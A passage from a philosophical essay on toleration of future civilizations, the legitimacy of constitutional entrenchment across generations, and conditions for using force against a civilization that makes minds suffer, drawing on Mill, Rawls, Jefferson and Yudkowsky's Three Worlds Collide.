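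| Fair terms | Denial of equal basic liberties | Tolerate | Reject, if the workers could be citizens | Reject | Reject if permanent | Some, if they have rivals |
| Right to reasons | Rules without reasons that everyone affected could share | Tolerate | Reject, if the workers can understand reasons | Reject | Reject if permanent | Some, if they try to justify themselves |
| Avoidance of cruelty | Cruelty and the fear of it | Tolerate | Reject | Reject | Distrust | Much for their own sake, less for their victims' |

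### Admitting that liberalism takes a side

None of these grounds is neutral, and some liberals say so. Carlsmith thinks drawing a line between peaceful paperclip-makers and torturers probably requires human values, or at least values that not every agent shares. He denies that liberalism is a fully "neutral arbiter", and he does not claim that most intelligent beings would come to agree with it.

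Lowe goes further and treats freedom as an objective value that every liberal theory includes. In her view, critics misunderstand liberals when they expect them to accept everything. Liberals believe that many ways of living are good, but not all, so a liberal is applying her principles when she says that a life spent enslaving others is not a good one.

This resolves the dilemma of procedural endorsement. The endorser rejects the abolition of free choice and admits that he does so because he values free choice. He can still accept nearly everything else his descendants choose.

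A liberal who bases toleration on the value of autonomy can no longer claim to be neutral between ways of life. If he has told religious parents that the law takes no side between their way of life and others, he should take it back. He also has to say what sort of value autonomy has. If he follows Lowe, he must defend the claim that freedom is objectively valuable against descendants who may have studied ethics for ten thousand years longer than he has. The moral uncertainty that made him slow to condemn the pi-reciters ought to make him less sure about autonomy as well. If he follows Carlsmith, he doesn't have to defend that claim, but he may have to admit that descendants who stop caring about freedom are not making a mistake by any standard of their own.

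### Relying on several grounds at once

A liberal could try to reach more people by offering all the grounds for toleration together. A believer might accept toleration for the sake of her conscience, and a philosopher because he thinks people deserve reasons. Carlsmith adds practical benefits that might persuade people who don't care about either ground. Tolerant societies attract talented immigrants, as when German scientists ended up working on the American atomic bomb rather than for the Nazis. Secure boundaries also save what people would otherwise spend on fighting.

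All five grounds support leaving the harmless civilization alone and condemning the cruel one if its workers are as capable as human adults. A liberal can be more confident in these verdicts than in any single theory that supports them.

The difficulty comes when the grounds conflict. Suppose an authority that cannot be removed lets anyone emigrate to a pleasant neighbouring planet. Kukathas would probably tolerate it and Rawls would not. If one ground is enough to refuse toleration, every ground we add makes us less tolerant. If all of them must support refusal, we must tolerate this authority, and we could not object to the use of very simple minds that suffer and have no aims. Any rule in between gives some grounds more weight than others, which the liberal hoped to avoid by offering all of them.

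Agreement of this kind can also be fragile. People who tolerate their neighbours only because they would suffer too much in a fight will stop when that is no longer true. A liberal who relies on such allies gets a larger coalition, but she can't count on it when one side grows much stronger than the other.

### Whom the reasons must persuade

Perhaps liberals worry too much about whether descendants would accept their reasons. A burglar may see nothing wrong with burglary, but his victims can object without first convincing him. The philosophers Besch defends against Forst would say that an argument can be correct even if not everyone can accept it. The cruel citizens' indifference to the workers' pain is not evidence that the pain does not matter.

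We also don't need people's agreement to leave them alone. A doctor can keep a patient's secrets even if the patient wouldn't mind gossip. We can likewise respect the independence of descendants who don't value it. We urgently need reasons they could accept only when we want to refuse them toleration.

The drawback is that persecutors have reasoned in the same way. Forst mentions Bossuet, a French Catholic bishop of Bayle's time, who believed that he had the truth and was therefore entitled to use force. Bayle warned that this principle could turn any crime into an act of religion. Descendants who were sure that we were wrong could use it against our books and monuments, or against any of us who had survived.

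As one safeguard, Kymlicka distinguishes what liberals should believe from what they may impose. The Pueblo may be wrong to penalise converts, but outsiders who think so still have to ask how serious the wrong is, whether members accept it, whether dissenters can leave, and what promises earlier governments made. Someone can therefore judge a descendant civilization by a standard its members reject without claiming a right to impose it on them.

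It would also help to ask whether our reasons make sense to the people we want to protect, whether or not they make sense to the people we are criticising. A manufactured worker can object to her pain without a theory of autonomy, and a prisoner who wants to publish her arguments already values what we would defend.

The abdicating civilization is the hardest case, because its contented subjects may agree with their rulers. We can tell the woman who shrugged that a grandchild might want to choose even if she does not, and that keeping the vote would be very little burden to her. But the authority may have made sure that no grandchild will ever want to choose. We could then object only because we believe that people ought to be able to choose, and we would have to admit that she does not share this belief.

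## What earlier generations may settle for later ones

Anyone alive today who objects to the cruel civilization, or to a future in which nobody ever wants to choose, will probably be dead before it arrives. To do more than object, she has to act now, perhaps by writing a ban into a constitution and hoping it lasts. That looks a lot like the control over descendants that toleration is supposed to rule out.

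### Interfering with people who are not born yet

People can interfere with others who do not yet exist, because an act and its effects can be centuries apart. If someone buries a bomb with a two-hundred-year fuse, it will kill anyone standing there when it goes off, even though none of them had been born when she buried it. Similarly, a constitution that nobody can amend constrains no one until some people want to change it and find that they can't.

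According to Rose's *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations* (2016), the political theorist Ludvig Beckman grants that our decisions affect later people's lives but denies that our laws bind them. He argues that a majority of later people can repeal whatever they inherit, so the laws that remain are ones they have accepted. Rose replies that generations overlap, so people born just after a law passes may live under it for decades before they outnumber those who were alive at the time. Beckman's argument is stronger for people born centuries later, but it covers only laws that a majority can repeal, not unamendable clauses.

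### Paternalism toward future people

Paternalism means interfering with someone for her own good. Bengtson (2019), in *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, argues that we can treat future people paternalistically if our choice meets three conditions:

1. It does not prevent the future person from coming into existence.
2. She could make the choice herself later without significant disadvantage.
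3. There is no significant uncertainty, when we choose, about what she will prefer.

These are conditions for paternalism toward future people to be possible, not for it to be justified. Bengtson is thinking particularly of constitutional policies that people adopt because they do not trust their successors to choose wisely.

A constitutional ban on manufacturing minds that suffer, for example, meets the first condition, since there will be citizens living under it (although, because of the non-identity problem, they may be different people from those who would have lived without it). It meets the second because those citizens could debate the matter and pass a ban themselves. It probably fails the third for citizens living a thousand years from now, since we have little idea whether they will want suffering workers. It might meet all three for our grandchildren, whose wishes we can guess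 better.

Even then the ban would not be paternalistic toward the citizens, because its purpose is to protect the workers from them. Similarly, a law against assault restricts violent people to protect their victims, and people don't generally call it paternalistic. The ban would not be paternalistic toward the workers either, because it would protect them from other people, not from their own choices. It would be paternalistic, and much harder to defend, if it stopped a worker who understands her alternatives and still wants her painful job, or a citizen who wants to do that job himself.

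Compulsory physics lessons for the pi-reciters would be paternalistic if we knew they would rather recite. A ban on authorities that cannot be removed is partly paternalistic, because it protects voters from their own decision, but it also protects their grandchildren from that decision.

So the citizens of the cruel civilization can't complain that a ban on cruelty treats them like children. They could still ask what gives people who died long ago the authority to make laws for them.

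### Whether the earth belongs to the living

The most famous version of this complaint comes from Jefferson, in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter he wrote in Paris in September 1789. He thought it self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct" to the living, which means that they may use it and enjoy what it produces, but may not use it up or leave it in debt. His argument runs roughly as follows:

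1. When a man dies, his land returns to society. His heirs and creditors get it only because society's laws give it to them.
2. When a whole generation dies, there is no larger society above it whose laws could pass its debts to the next.
3. One generation therefore stands to another as one independent nation stands to another, and neither can bind the other.

Jefferson imagines that Louis XIV and Louis XV had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rent in France. He argues that the French would not have to hand their country over to the Genoese, because they have as much right to the soil as their ancestors had. He applies the same reasoning to laws. Using mortality tables, he calculates that half of the adults alive at any moment will be dead in a little under nineteen years. He concludes that every constitution and law expires after nineteen years, and that anyone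 who enforces one for longer is using force without right.

Jefferson anticipated Beckman's reply that later people can always repeal what they dislike. He wrote that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if majorities could always get their way. In practice, factions take over assemblies, bribery corrupts them, and representation is unequal. Rules that last until someone repeals them therefore give earlier generations an advantage over later ones.

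Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790) that the idea was a great one but did not fit "the course of human affairs". A government that expired every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, and might leave the country without a government between constitutions. Property rights would lapse too, and people would fight over them.

Madison also objected on principle. He argued that the living have a claim to the earth only in its natural state, and that they owe something for the improvements the dead made to it. Some debts, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion, benefit later generations. New members of a society never expressly agree even to majority rule. If we can't presume that they consent to laws they do not oppose, he thought, every law would need a new vote whenever somebody came of age.

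This idea of tacit assent works for laws that people could change if they objected. It fails for an unamendable clause, because silence is poor evidence of agreement when objecting would achieve nothing. The argument from improvements is better. If we leave our descendants the machines on which minds can run, we might reasonably attach the condition that nobody use them for torture. But Madison added that the burdens the dead place on the living must not exceed the benefits they leave them, so the gift would not entitle us to choose our descendants' religion as well.

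In *The Aspirational Constitution*, Dorf (2012) makes a similar distinction. He agrees that a constitution seems at first to burden later generations, but thinks that for ground rules, such as the length of an official's term, the benefits to those generations easily outweigh the burden. A ban on cruelty is harder to defend this way because its benefits go mainly to the workers, while the citizens bear the burden.

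Jefferson's principle that the earth belongs to the living helps the citizens less than it appears to. The workers are alive too, so the earth also belongs to them, and the citizens can't use the principle to defend their treatment of the workers. Jefferson himself enslaved hundreds of people, although he wrote that the living are masters of their own persons.

### Who has the last word?

The Italian philosopher Alessandro Ferrara defends a modern alternative to Jefferson in *Sovereignty Across Generations* (2023). On his "sequential" view, a people spans many generations, and those alive at any time are only one segment of it. A constitutional court should speak for the whole people, so it must not let the commitments of earlier generations disappear. Ferrara contrasts this with a "serial" view, on which each generation takes over the constitution like the buyer of a used car, who has no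 duty to use it as the previous owner did.

In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) defends the serial view with two ideas. Under the first, which he calls "the last word", doctors should follow the latest version of a patient's instructions about her future medical care, provided that she was lucid when she wrote it. Under the second, "the living word", people should have power over a decision roughly in proportion to how much it affects them. Since today's decisions can't affect the dead in any significant way, the dead should have no power over them.

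Ferrara worries about a country in which six generations in a row overhaul the constitution, for example by replacing a presidential system with a parliamentary one, or two chambers with one. He thinks such a country would barely have a constitution, and that the serial view can't explain what has gone wrong. Gosseries agrees that the upheaval may be bad, but because of cost, uncertainty and perhaps a loss of identity, not because any of the six generations acted illegitimately. He also imagines the reverse, a people who keep an inefficient and possibly unfair system because an unwise first generation set it up. He says neither case refutes either view, because both views concern only legitimacy, not everything that makes a constitution good or bad.

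He distinguishes between leaving later people institutions and claiming authority over those people. He thinks justice requires us to leave them certain institutions, including decision-making procedures and fundamental rights, and we may have good reasons to make some of these hard to change. But he denies that later people would act illegitimately if they set our rules aside. They might still follow the amendment rules they inherit, because predictability and peaceful transitions are valuable.

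Gosseries seems right about this. Suppose our descendants repeal a ban on cruelty and start manufacturing workers who suffer. We would have little standing to complain that they ignored our instructions, but the workers would have a very strong complaint, even if we had never written a ban. The idea of the living word also supports their complaint, since the decision affects nobody more than them.

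The sequential view would help the workers only if the founders happened to oppose the practice. If the founders had permitted it, their commitments would count in its favour. The view also limits us, because if a people spans generations, those alive now are only one part of it and have no more right to speak for the whole than later generations will.

### No generation starts from nothing

Rose thinks that even people who accept all this cannot leave their descendants entirely free by writing no lasting rules. Earlier people still determine who will exist, what language those people will speak and what condition the planet will be in. Later people could determine all of this themselves only if they inherited nothing and were all alive at once.

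He adds that the demand for full self-determination contradicts itself. If we refuse to impose any values on our descendants so that they can govern themselves, we still impose the value of self-determination, which they may not want. This objection is weaker than it looks, because people can more easily decline a freedom we leave them than recover one we take away. His better point is that if we leave the next generation completely unbound, we also leave it free to bind everyone after it, as the abdicating voters do. Keeping every generation free requires at least one rule against taking that freedom away.

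Rose instead proposes "reflective paternalism", which means accepting that we will shape later people's lives whatever we do, and taking their future right to self-determination into account when we make decisions. The attitude is sensible, but the name is misleading, because much of our influence on distant people would not be paternalism by Bengtson's conditions, since we don't know what they will prefer. Unavoidable influence also doesn't excuse influence we could easily avoid, just as parents can't justify choosing their daughter's husband on the grounds that they inevitably shape her character.

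In *Generational Sovereignty*, Gosseries (2016) distinguishes a generation's jurisdictional sovereignty, roughly its authority, from its effective sovereignty, roughly how much it can do with that authority. We could leave our descendants full legal authority over a ruined planet and still leave them very little to decide. Gosseries considers seventeen proposals for institutions that look after future people, and argues that most would distribute effective sovereignty more fairly while restricting jurisdictional sovereignty only a little.

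### From persuasion to unamendable clauses

People who want to discourage cruelty among their descendants have several tools, some harder to undo than others. The mildest are persuasion and education. We can leave behind arguments, films and good schools, which is not interference by Godfrey-Smith's standard. These are also the only tools that could stop descendants from wanting workers who suffer in the first place. But they are unreliable, since later people can destroy the films or dismiss them as outdated. Education can also turn into control if schools teach children never to question the lesson.

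An ordinary legal right is a little stronger. A majority can repeal it, but the delays that annoyed Jefferson would give it some protection. Opponents of the right have to organise, win seats and pass a bill, while its supporters only have to block the bill. *Whose constitution?* (Tremmel, 2019) uses the phrase "endurance by default" for constitutions that stay in force until objections reach a certain level of support.

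Entrenchment means making a rule hard or impossible for later people to change, usually by requiring a supermajority. As Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Inviolable* explains, amending Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, takes a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the two bodies that make federal law. If a ban on cruelty were entrenched this way, just over a third of the members of either body could block its repeal.

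The same rule can protect a bad provision. The *Intergenerational Justice Review*'s *Editorial* (2016) notes that a rigid constitution may make no difference while later generations share the founders' values. A problem arises when most people come to think a provision is wrong but fall short of the supermajority needed to remove it. Because the manufactured workers have no votes, a supermajority rule protects them only while enough citizens care about them.

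The strongest tool is the unamendable clause. Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which dates from 1949 and reflects the same fears as militant democracy, forbids any amendment that would affect the principles in Articles 1 and 20, including human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also forbids amendments that weaken the federal system's basic structure. Article 81 also limits how the Basic Law may be changed. In the English text from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, it bars laws passed under a special emergency procedure from amending the Basic Law.

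Germany's choice of what to protect is unusual. Tremmel cites the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who studied 735 past and present constitutions. None was wholly unamendable, but 28% contained at least one unamendable provision. Among the constitutions in effect after the Second World War, fewer than 30% protected basic rights this way. More than a hundred constitutions protect the republican form of government, and some protect a monarchy.

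The United States Constitution is a worse example. Until 1808, Article 5, which Tremmel quotes, prohibited amending two clauses, one of which kept Congress from banning the import of slaves. The founders shielded a cruel practice from anyone who might have voted to stop it sooner, though they at least set a date for that protection to end.

A liberal who opposes an irremovable authority has to explain why an unamendable ban on cruelty is any better, since both permanently take a decision away from later people. Part of the answer is that self-determination never gave the citizens authority to make the workers suffer, so banning cruelty takes away nothing they were entitled to. But an unamendable ban also stops them from deciding what counts as cruelty, which they may come to understand much better than we do.

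Some tools make later people reconsider without deciding for them. Tremmel proposes constitutional reform commissions that meet at fixed intervals, so that each generation has its say without the constitution lapsing in the meantime. Rose describes several other tools, including political theorist Dennis Thompson's proposal for a trustee who would protect later people's democratic process and could call conventions to update its rules. Kristian Ekeli would reserve 5% of the seats in parliament for representatives of future generations, and a qualified majority of them could delay a harmful bill for up to two years. A similar delay might give the cruel civilization's opponents time to show the public what the workers' lives would be like.

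### A worked example

Descendants could repeal a ban on cruelty because they have become crueller or because they have discovered that the ban was a mistake. Either way they would say they had learned better, and an unamendable clause would block both kinds of repeal. Whether to use such a clause depends on how likely each kind is, and on how much harm would come from allowing the first or blocking the second.

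Suppose a generation is deciding how to protect a ban on manufacturing minds that suffer. If it passes an ordinary law, there is a 20% chance that descendants will repeal it to exploit suffering workers, which would do 100 units of harm. There is also a 30% chance that the ban is a serious moral mistake, for example because it forbids the brief, painful experiments needed to cure a disease that affects all digital minds. Such a mistake does 40 units of harm if descendants can't correct it, but under an ordinary law they correct it at once.

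An unamendable clause stops only half of the cruel repeals, because citizens ignore their courts in the other half. It also blocks half of the corrections. A two-thirds rule stops 40% of the cruel repeals but blocks only one correction in six. Compared with an ordinary law, the unamendable clause prevents 20% × 50% × 100 = 10 units of expected harm and causes 30% × 50% × 40 = 6, a net benefit of 4 units. The two-thirds rule prevents 8 units and causes 2, a net benefit of 6.

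| What changes | Unamendable clause | Two-thirds rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 − 6 = +4 | 8 − 2 = +6 |
| A mistake does as much harm as cruelty (100 units) | 10 − 15 = −5 | 8 − 5 = +3 |
| Both protections stop half as many cruel repeals | 5 − 6 = −1 | 4 − 2 = +2 |
| The chance of a mistake is 60% | 10 − 12 = −2 | 8 − 4 = +4 |
| The chance of a mistake is 5% | 10 − 1 = +9 | 8 − 0.3 = +7.7 |
| Nobody can ever break or amend the clause | 20 − 12 = +8 | 8 − 2 = +6 |
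| Nobody can ever break or amend the clause, and a mistake does 100 units of harm | 20 − 30 = −10 | 8 − 5 = +3 |

With the other starting numbers fixed, the unamendable clause becomes worse than an ordinary law if the chance of a mistake is above 50%, or if a mistake does more than about 67 units of harm. The clause is better than the two-thirds rule only if the chance of a mistake is below 15%. So even someone who is fairly confident in her ban may do better to let a large majority change it.

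The last two rows matter if an AI could enforce a constitution permanently, as Finnveden and colleagues think possible. This would make a good clause more valuable and a bad one much worse, so the more power we have to enforce a constitution, the more reason we have to be careful about what we entrench in it.

A mistake in this ban could easily be as harmful as the cruelty it prevents, since both would involve suffering. If the disease is agonising and every digital mind has it, forbidding the cure could be a catastrophe. The view that extreme suffering outweighs everything else therefore does not necessarily favour entrenchment.

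Founders who want an unamendable ban in a constitution should make it narrow, because descendants can protect more beings with ordinary laws but cannot repeal a ban that forbids too much. A clause against torturing minds for entertainment or profit is much less likely to turn out to be a mistake than one against ever creating a mind that suffers. Founders should use unamendable clauses only to forbid harm, never to keep a practice from being forbidden, as the American founders did when they protected the slave trade.

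### Legislating without consent

The calculation leaves out who gets to choose the numbers. In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill writes that if some set of values will become permanent regardless, we should push for open-minded and morally exploratory ones, though removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, accepts that MacAskill means well, but says that he, or the movement he is shaping, is presuming to act as humanity's partial legislator without authorisation from living or future people.

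Schliesser also thinks that MacAskill wants a plurality of values without taking seriously the people who disagree with him most. Real toleration would have to include people who are closed-minded or wary of moral experiments. Drawing on Kukathas, he says it is very bad to be implicated in ends one finds repugnant, and he expects people who feel ignored to resist. For example, a devout parent might well see "morally exploratory" schools as an attack on her faith.

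The objection that future people haven't consented would rule out nearly everything we do, including having children and building dams, because they can't consent to any of it. The objection that living people haven't consented is stronger, because we can ask them. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, argue that the case for giving priority to the long-term future is more robust for institutions than for individual action, and that its conflicts with freedom, legitimacy and democracy are less obvious on inspection. That is most plausible when a legislature adopts an institution after a public debate that opponents had a fair chance to win, and much less plausible when a small group quietly designs the institution and presents it to everyone else.

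Schliesser's objection is also more serious for some tools than for others. Someone who writes a book against cruelty needs nobody's permission, because readers can stop reading. People who want an unamendable clause need far more support because, like the abdicating voters, they would be making a decision that those bound by it could never reverse. The best substitute for later citizens' consent is a justification they could test for themselves and a practical way to change the clause if it turns out to be wrong.

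Leaving out the ban would not avoid the problem of consent either. Without it, the citizens could manufacture workers who suffer, and the workers would not have consented to that.

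## When force against a cruel civilization could be justified

A constitutional ban on cruelty does nothing once citizens repeal it or stop obeying it, and dead founders can't enforce it. The question of force arises only if some of the earlier people are still alive, or if another branch of their descendants lives nearby and is strong enough to act. Suppose that people on a neighbouring planet, descended from the same founders, find out how the cruel civilization treats its manufactured workers. Even if they agree that nobody should tolerate this treatment, and they have warships, it does not follow that they may use them.

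Mulligan (2015), in *The Limits of Liberal Tolerance*, thinks that calling something intolerable implies that some responsible community ought to act against it, but the action may be very mild. If we refuse to tolerate a dog jumping on visitors, we train the dog. Having it put down would also stop the jumping, but the offence is far too small to justify that.

Neighbours who leave the cruel civilization alone only because they would lose a war are not tolerating it. The same is true of the father in Affolter's *Tolerance as a Moral and Political Virtue* (2010), who spares his son's death metal records only because he expects the craze to pass. The neighbours still have every reason to look for another way to help the workers.

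### Mill on the Mormons

Under Mill's harm principle, a society may use power against its own members to protect others, but Mill was much more reluctant to let one society use power against another. His example, at the end of the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, is the Mormons, who had settled in Utah after mobs drove them from their earlier homes. Some people in Britain thought it would be right to send an expedition to stop them practising polygamy. Mill disliked polygamy and thought it put half the community in chains, but he wrote that he was "not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilized".

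He attached conditions to this. The Mormons must not attack other nations, and they must leave anyone dissatisfied completely free to go. He also assumed that the women who suffered under polygamy had not asked outsiders for help. While all this held, outsiders could send missionaries to preach against the custom and oppose it by fair means among their own people.

The cruel civilization attacks no other nation, but its workers can't leave, so Mill's argument against intervention does not cover it. His condition about asking for help is harder to apply. He took the silence of the women in Utah as a sign that they accepted their situation, but that inference is reasonable only for people who can complain. If a designer has built workers who can't imagine that outsiders exist, their silence is not evidence that they accept their situation. Even if a worker managed to ask for help, her request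 would not settle whether an invasion would make her better off.

Mill's rule against forcing others to be civilized had a large exception for peoples he called barbarous. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, also from 1859, he argued that the ordinary rules between nations do not cover them, because they would not follow the rules in return and because conquest might do them good. He used the essay to defend the annexation of Oudh, an Indian state, by the East India Company, where he had worked for thirty-five years.

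Like Mill's exclusion of "backward" societies from the harm principle, an exception that permits force against "barbarous" descendants could apply to almost any descendants the neighbours disliked. A rule about particular practices would be harder to abuse, because others could check whether workers suffer and whether they are allowed to leave. A judgment that a whole people is barbarous is much harder to test, and it can excuse taking over their schools and temples as well as their factories.

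### Rawls's law of peoples

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls applies his original position to relations between societies. He imagines representatives of each people choosing rules for their dealings without knowing how large or powerful their own people are. He thinks they would agree to respect one another's independence and human rights, to fight only in self-defence, and generally not to intervene in one another's affairs.

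The rules protect some societies that are not liberal but are what Rawls calls decent, meaning that they are peaceful, respect basic human rights and have some way of consulting their members. His example is Kazanistan, an imaginary Muslim country where only Muslims may hold high office but the government listens to dissent and lets people of other religions worship. Rawls says liberal peoples should treat Kazanistan as an equal and should not use military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to change it.

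For Rawls, outlaw states, which are aggressive or violate basic human rights, have no claim to toleration. In a note, he imagines a developed society like the Aztecs that is harmless to its neighbours but enslaves its lower class and keeps the younger slaves for human sacrifice. He would first try to persuade its rulers that nobody can cooperate with them on these terms. If the abuses were extreme and sanctions failed, he would accept intervention by force.

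The cruel civilization closely resembles this example, provided that "human rights" cover nonhuman minds. The abdicating civilization looks more like what Rawls calls a benevolent absolutism, which respects human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. He would not count it as a full member of the society of peoples, but it would still have the right to defend itself against attack.

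The political philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects that Rawls is inconsistent. Within a liberal society, Rawls tolerates citizens with illiberal beliefs but won't let them use the government to deny others equal basic liberties, yet he tolerates foreign governments that do this. He treats Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim country, like a citizen with unusual beliefs, even though its government rules over people who may not share those beliefs. Liberal countries' respect for Kazanistan's people as a whole does little for a Christian there who wants to be prime minister but is barred from the office.

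Rawls answers that peoples care about their self-respect, and that a decent people is more likely to reform itself if others treat it as an equal. That could well be true of Kazanistan. But Tan's objection exposes a more serious difficulty with the cruel civilization, because Rawls's representatives speak for whole peoples. If the citizens choose the civilization's representative, nobody speaks for the workers, and Rawls has to rely on human rights to protect them.

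Mulligan objects that Rawls's division between decent peoples and the rest is unnecessary. He prefers a continuum of responses, from private messages to foreign leaders, through formal diplomatic protests and covert action, to war as a last resort. He sees criticism as a weak form of intolerance, and thinks it may be all that Kazanistan deserves. Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "toleration". By Godfrey-Smith's standard, civil criticism is not interference, so a liberal could keep criticising Kazanistan and still tolerate it.

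Mulligan and Rawls still disagree about whether liberal governments should offer incentives for reform. Mulligan supports using the prospect of joining bodies like the European Union to encourage reform in Turkey, his example of a mildly illiberal state. Rawls thought liberal governments should not pay decent peoples to become more liberal, though private citizens could raise money for it. Mulligan seems right, as long as the state can decline the offer without losing anything it already had.

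Both set a high bar for war. Mulligan says it would be wrong to invade Turkey even if the government were sure to surrender at once and nobody would die. His view gives even less reason to attack the pi-reciters, because he considers Homogenousburg just. This is an imaginary liberal state where everyone is free to live differently but all choose the same way of life.

### Three Worlds Collide

Rawls and Mulligan wrote about liberals judging others. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), written partly to illustrate ideas about the nature of morality, a stronger species also judges the humans.

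In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, a human starship commanded by Akon meets an alien ship beside an exploded star. The aliens are friendly and send over what seems to be most of their literature. The crew learn that each alien parent may have a hundred children and then eat nearly all of them. The children are conscious by then, and they talk, run away and scream. The aliens' ancestors ate their children because they could not feed so many, but the adults now have the technology to bear only one child at a time. They refuse because they regard the sacrifice as the centre of morality, and their word for "good" means eating children.

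The crew call the aliens Babyeaters. The ship's pilot wants to return with an army, but any children they rescued would grow up wanting to eat their own. The crew can't decide whether to exterminate the species, imprison it or alter it. Meanwhile, the Babyeaters send a long, earnest message to persuade the humans to start eating babies.

Then a third ship arrives, carrying a species that calls itself the Super Happy People. They have abolished pain among themselves and feel the suffering of others as their own. They think much faster than humans and have far better technology. They find the Babyeaters unbearable, but they are also horrified by humans, who still let their children feel pain. When Akon says that humans have chosen to live this way, the Super Happy leader replies that human children haven't, and that a child in pain doesn't think about what the pain means and only wants it to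 stop.

The Superhappies propose that all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young before the young become conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and unhappy love. The Superhappies would acquire a sense of humour and learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures. To compensate the Babyeaters, humans and Superhappies would also have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious. The Superhappies expect to impose the plan on the Babyeaters by force, and they are too strong for humanity to resist in battle.

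Akon accepts, and the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, many people kill themselves and their children before the Superhappies arrive to transform humanity. In the other, an officer responsible for the crew's sanity stuns Akon and takes command. The crew then blow up the sun of a human colony, killing about fifteen billion people. The explosion cuts the Superhappies off from the rest of humanity but leaves them free to rescue the Babyeaters' children.

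### A rule we could accept from someone stronger

Akon notices that the Superhappies have treated humans better than humans were going to treat the Babyeaters. His crew's best idea had been to alter the children, sterilise the adults, and imprison or kill the adults who resisted, and nobody had thought of offering the Babyeaters anything in return.

If the crew had relied on the rule that a civilization may use force to end anything it finds morally unbearable, the Superhappies could have used the same rule against them. One reader discussing *The Super Happy People*, the third part of the story, gave this as a reason not to attack the Babyeaters, since the next species might be stronger than us and dislike our values just as much.

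A rule against ever intervening would protect us from the Superhappies, but no Babyeater child would accept it. A slave owner would agree to a rule that outsiders must leave slave owners alone. So when we ask what rule we could accept, we have to imagine being the victims as well as the people whose customs are under threat.

A better, narrower rule would allow a civilization to use force against others who impose severe suffering on beings that have not accepted it and cannot escape it, but only if nothing milder will work and the rescuers change no more than they must. This rule covers the Babyeaters' children and the manufactured workers. It does not let the Superhappies abolish heartbreak among human adults, who can decide for themselves whether love is worth the risk.

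Human children are a harder case. In the story, doctors only partly numb a child's broken finger. If a doctor could safely take away severe pain and refused, the Superhappies would have a fair complaint on the child's behalf, and we should probably accept some pressure to change the practice. They would have no such complaint about embarrassment, which is rarely severe.

Another of the story's readers doubted that the two situations are alike, because the Superhappies' way of life might strike humans as a better version of what they already want, while nothing about human life attracts the Babyeaters. Someone else replied that the Babyeaters probably dislike suffering too but think eating their children matters more, much as humans think running their own lives matters more than avoiding pain. The narrower rule gives the same answer whoever is right, because it depends on what happens to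 the children.

If a powerful species objected to our chicken farms, most of us would hate for it to arrive shooting. We would want it to explain its objection, listen to our answer and make sure it had understood us. We would also want it to offer us something else to eat and give us time to switch. If it finally used force, we would want it to do no more than close the farms and then leave. We can hardly deny the same treatment to the citizens of the cruel civilization.

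### Necessity, proportion and a chance of success

These requests resemble the conditions that just war philosophers have long placed on fighting. A war must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would work. It must be proportionate, meaning that its harm is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. And it must have a reasonable chance of success.

Force can be necessary even if the neighbours have not tried every alternative, because some alternatives take too long. If the workers run at a thousand times human speed, they will live through ten thousand years of misery during a ten-year trade embargo. The neighbours could fairly skip a measure that had almost no chance of working soon.

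What is proportionate also depends on where the workers live. They live on the citizens' computers, so a bomb that destroyed the computers would kill the people it was meant to save. The neighbours must count those deaths, along with the deaths of children and of citizens who had opposed the practice. An attack that shut the machines down and preserved what was stored on them would be far better. A worker who has been switched off feels nothing, and her rescuers could restart her somewhere safe, which they could not do for a Babyeater child.

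An attack might fail, because the citizens could hide copies of their workers or threaten to torture them if it continued. Even a victory would leave the neighbours with a billion refugees who needed hardware to run on, and with angry citizens who still knew how to make more workers. In Yudkowsky's story, the officer who guards the crew's sanity tells the pilot that demanding a crusade is not enough: "You must say how you will change them, and to what."

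Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how the three conditions interact. Suppose that ending the practice would prevent 100 units of harm, that a war would do 30 units of harm whoever won, and that a failed war would do another 40 because the citizens would take revenge. With a 50% chance of success, the war would prevent 50 units of harm on average and cause 50, so it needs better odds than that to be worth fighting. Suppose also that an embargo has a 25% chance of ending the practice and does 5 units of harm, for an average net benefit of 20. The war would then need a chance of success above about 64% to do better than the embargo, so between 50% and 64% it would do more good than harm on average and still be the wrong choice.

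The calculation depends on the neighbours being honest about the odds. Mulligan discusses the objection that governments complain about oppression abroad only when it suits them. He answers that the officials he knew in the US national security community struggled with their moral obligations and rarely ignored them altogether. That is somewhat reassuring, but neighbours who stood to gain a planet full of powerful computers would be tempted to exaggerate the workers' pain. They would be easier to trust if they let other societies examine the evidence and promised beforehand not to keep any territory.

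Force could be justified if the suffering is as clear as in the original test case, the neighbours have a good chance of stopping it without killing the workers, and nothing milder is likely to work in time. The neighbours should aim to free the workers and stop the citizens from making more of them, but let the citizens keep their elections, their religion and their low opinion of the workers.

### Milder means

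The neighbours should begin with refuge, because it helps workers without forcing anything on the citizens. They could set aside machines and announce that any worker who reaches them can run on one. Refuge would not help workers the citizens refuse to send, but a few who got out could tell everyone else what their lives had been like.

The neighbours should also stop buying what the workers make. No one is obliged to buy from the citizens, and people who do are paying for the suffering. Stopping would be worthwhile even if it didn't change how the citizens behave.

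Bargaining comes next. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a conflict between ecologists who want to preserve wild nature and people who want to reduce wild animals' suffering. If the two sides fight for complete control with equal chances, each can expect only half of what it wants. But some of the ecologists might accept lifelike robot animals that feel nothing when eaten, and that compromise could give both sides more than half. The citizens of the cruel civilization may be easier to satisfy, because they want cheap labour and don't particularly want anyone to suffer. The neighbours could offer them designs for machines that do the same work without feeling anything.

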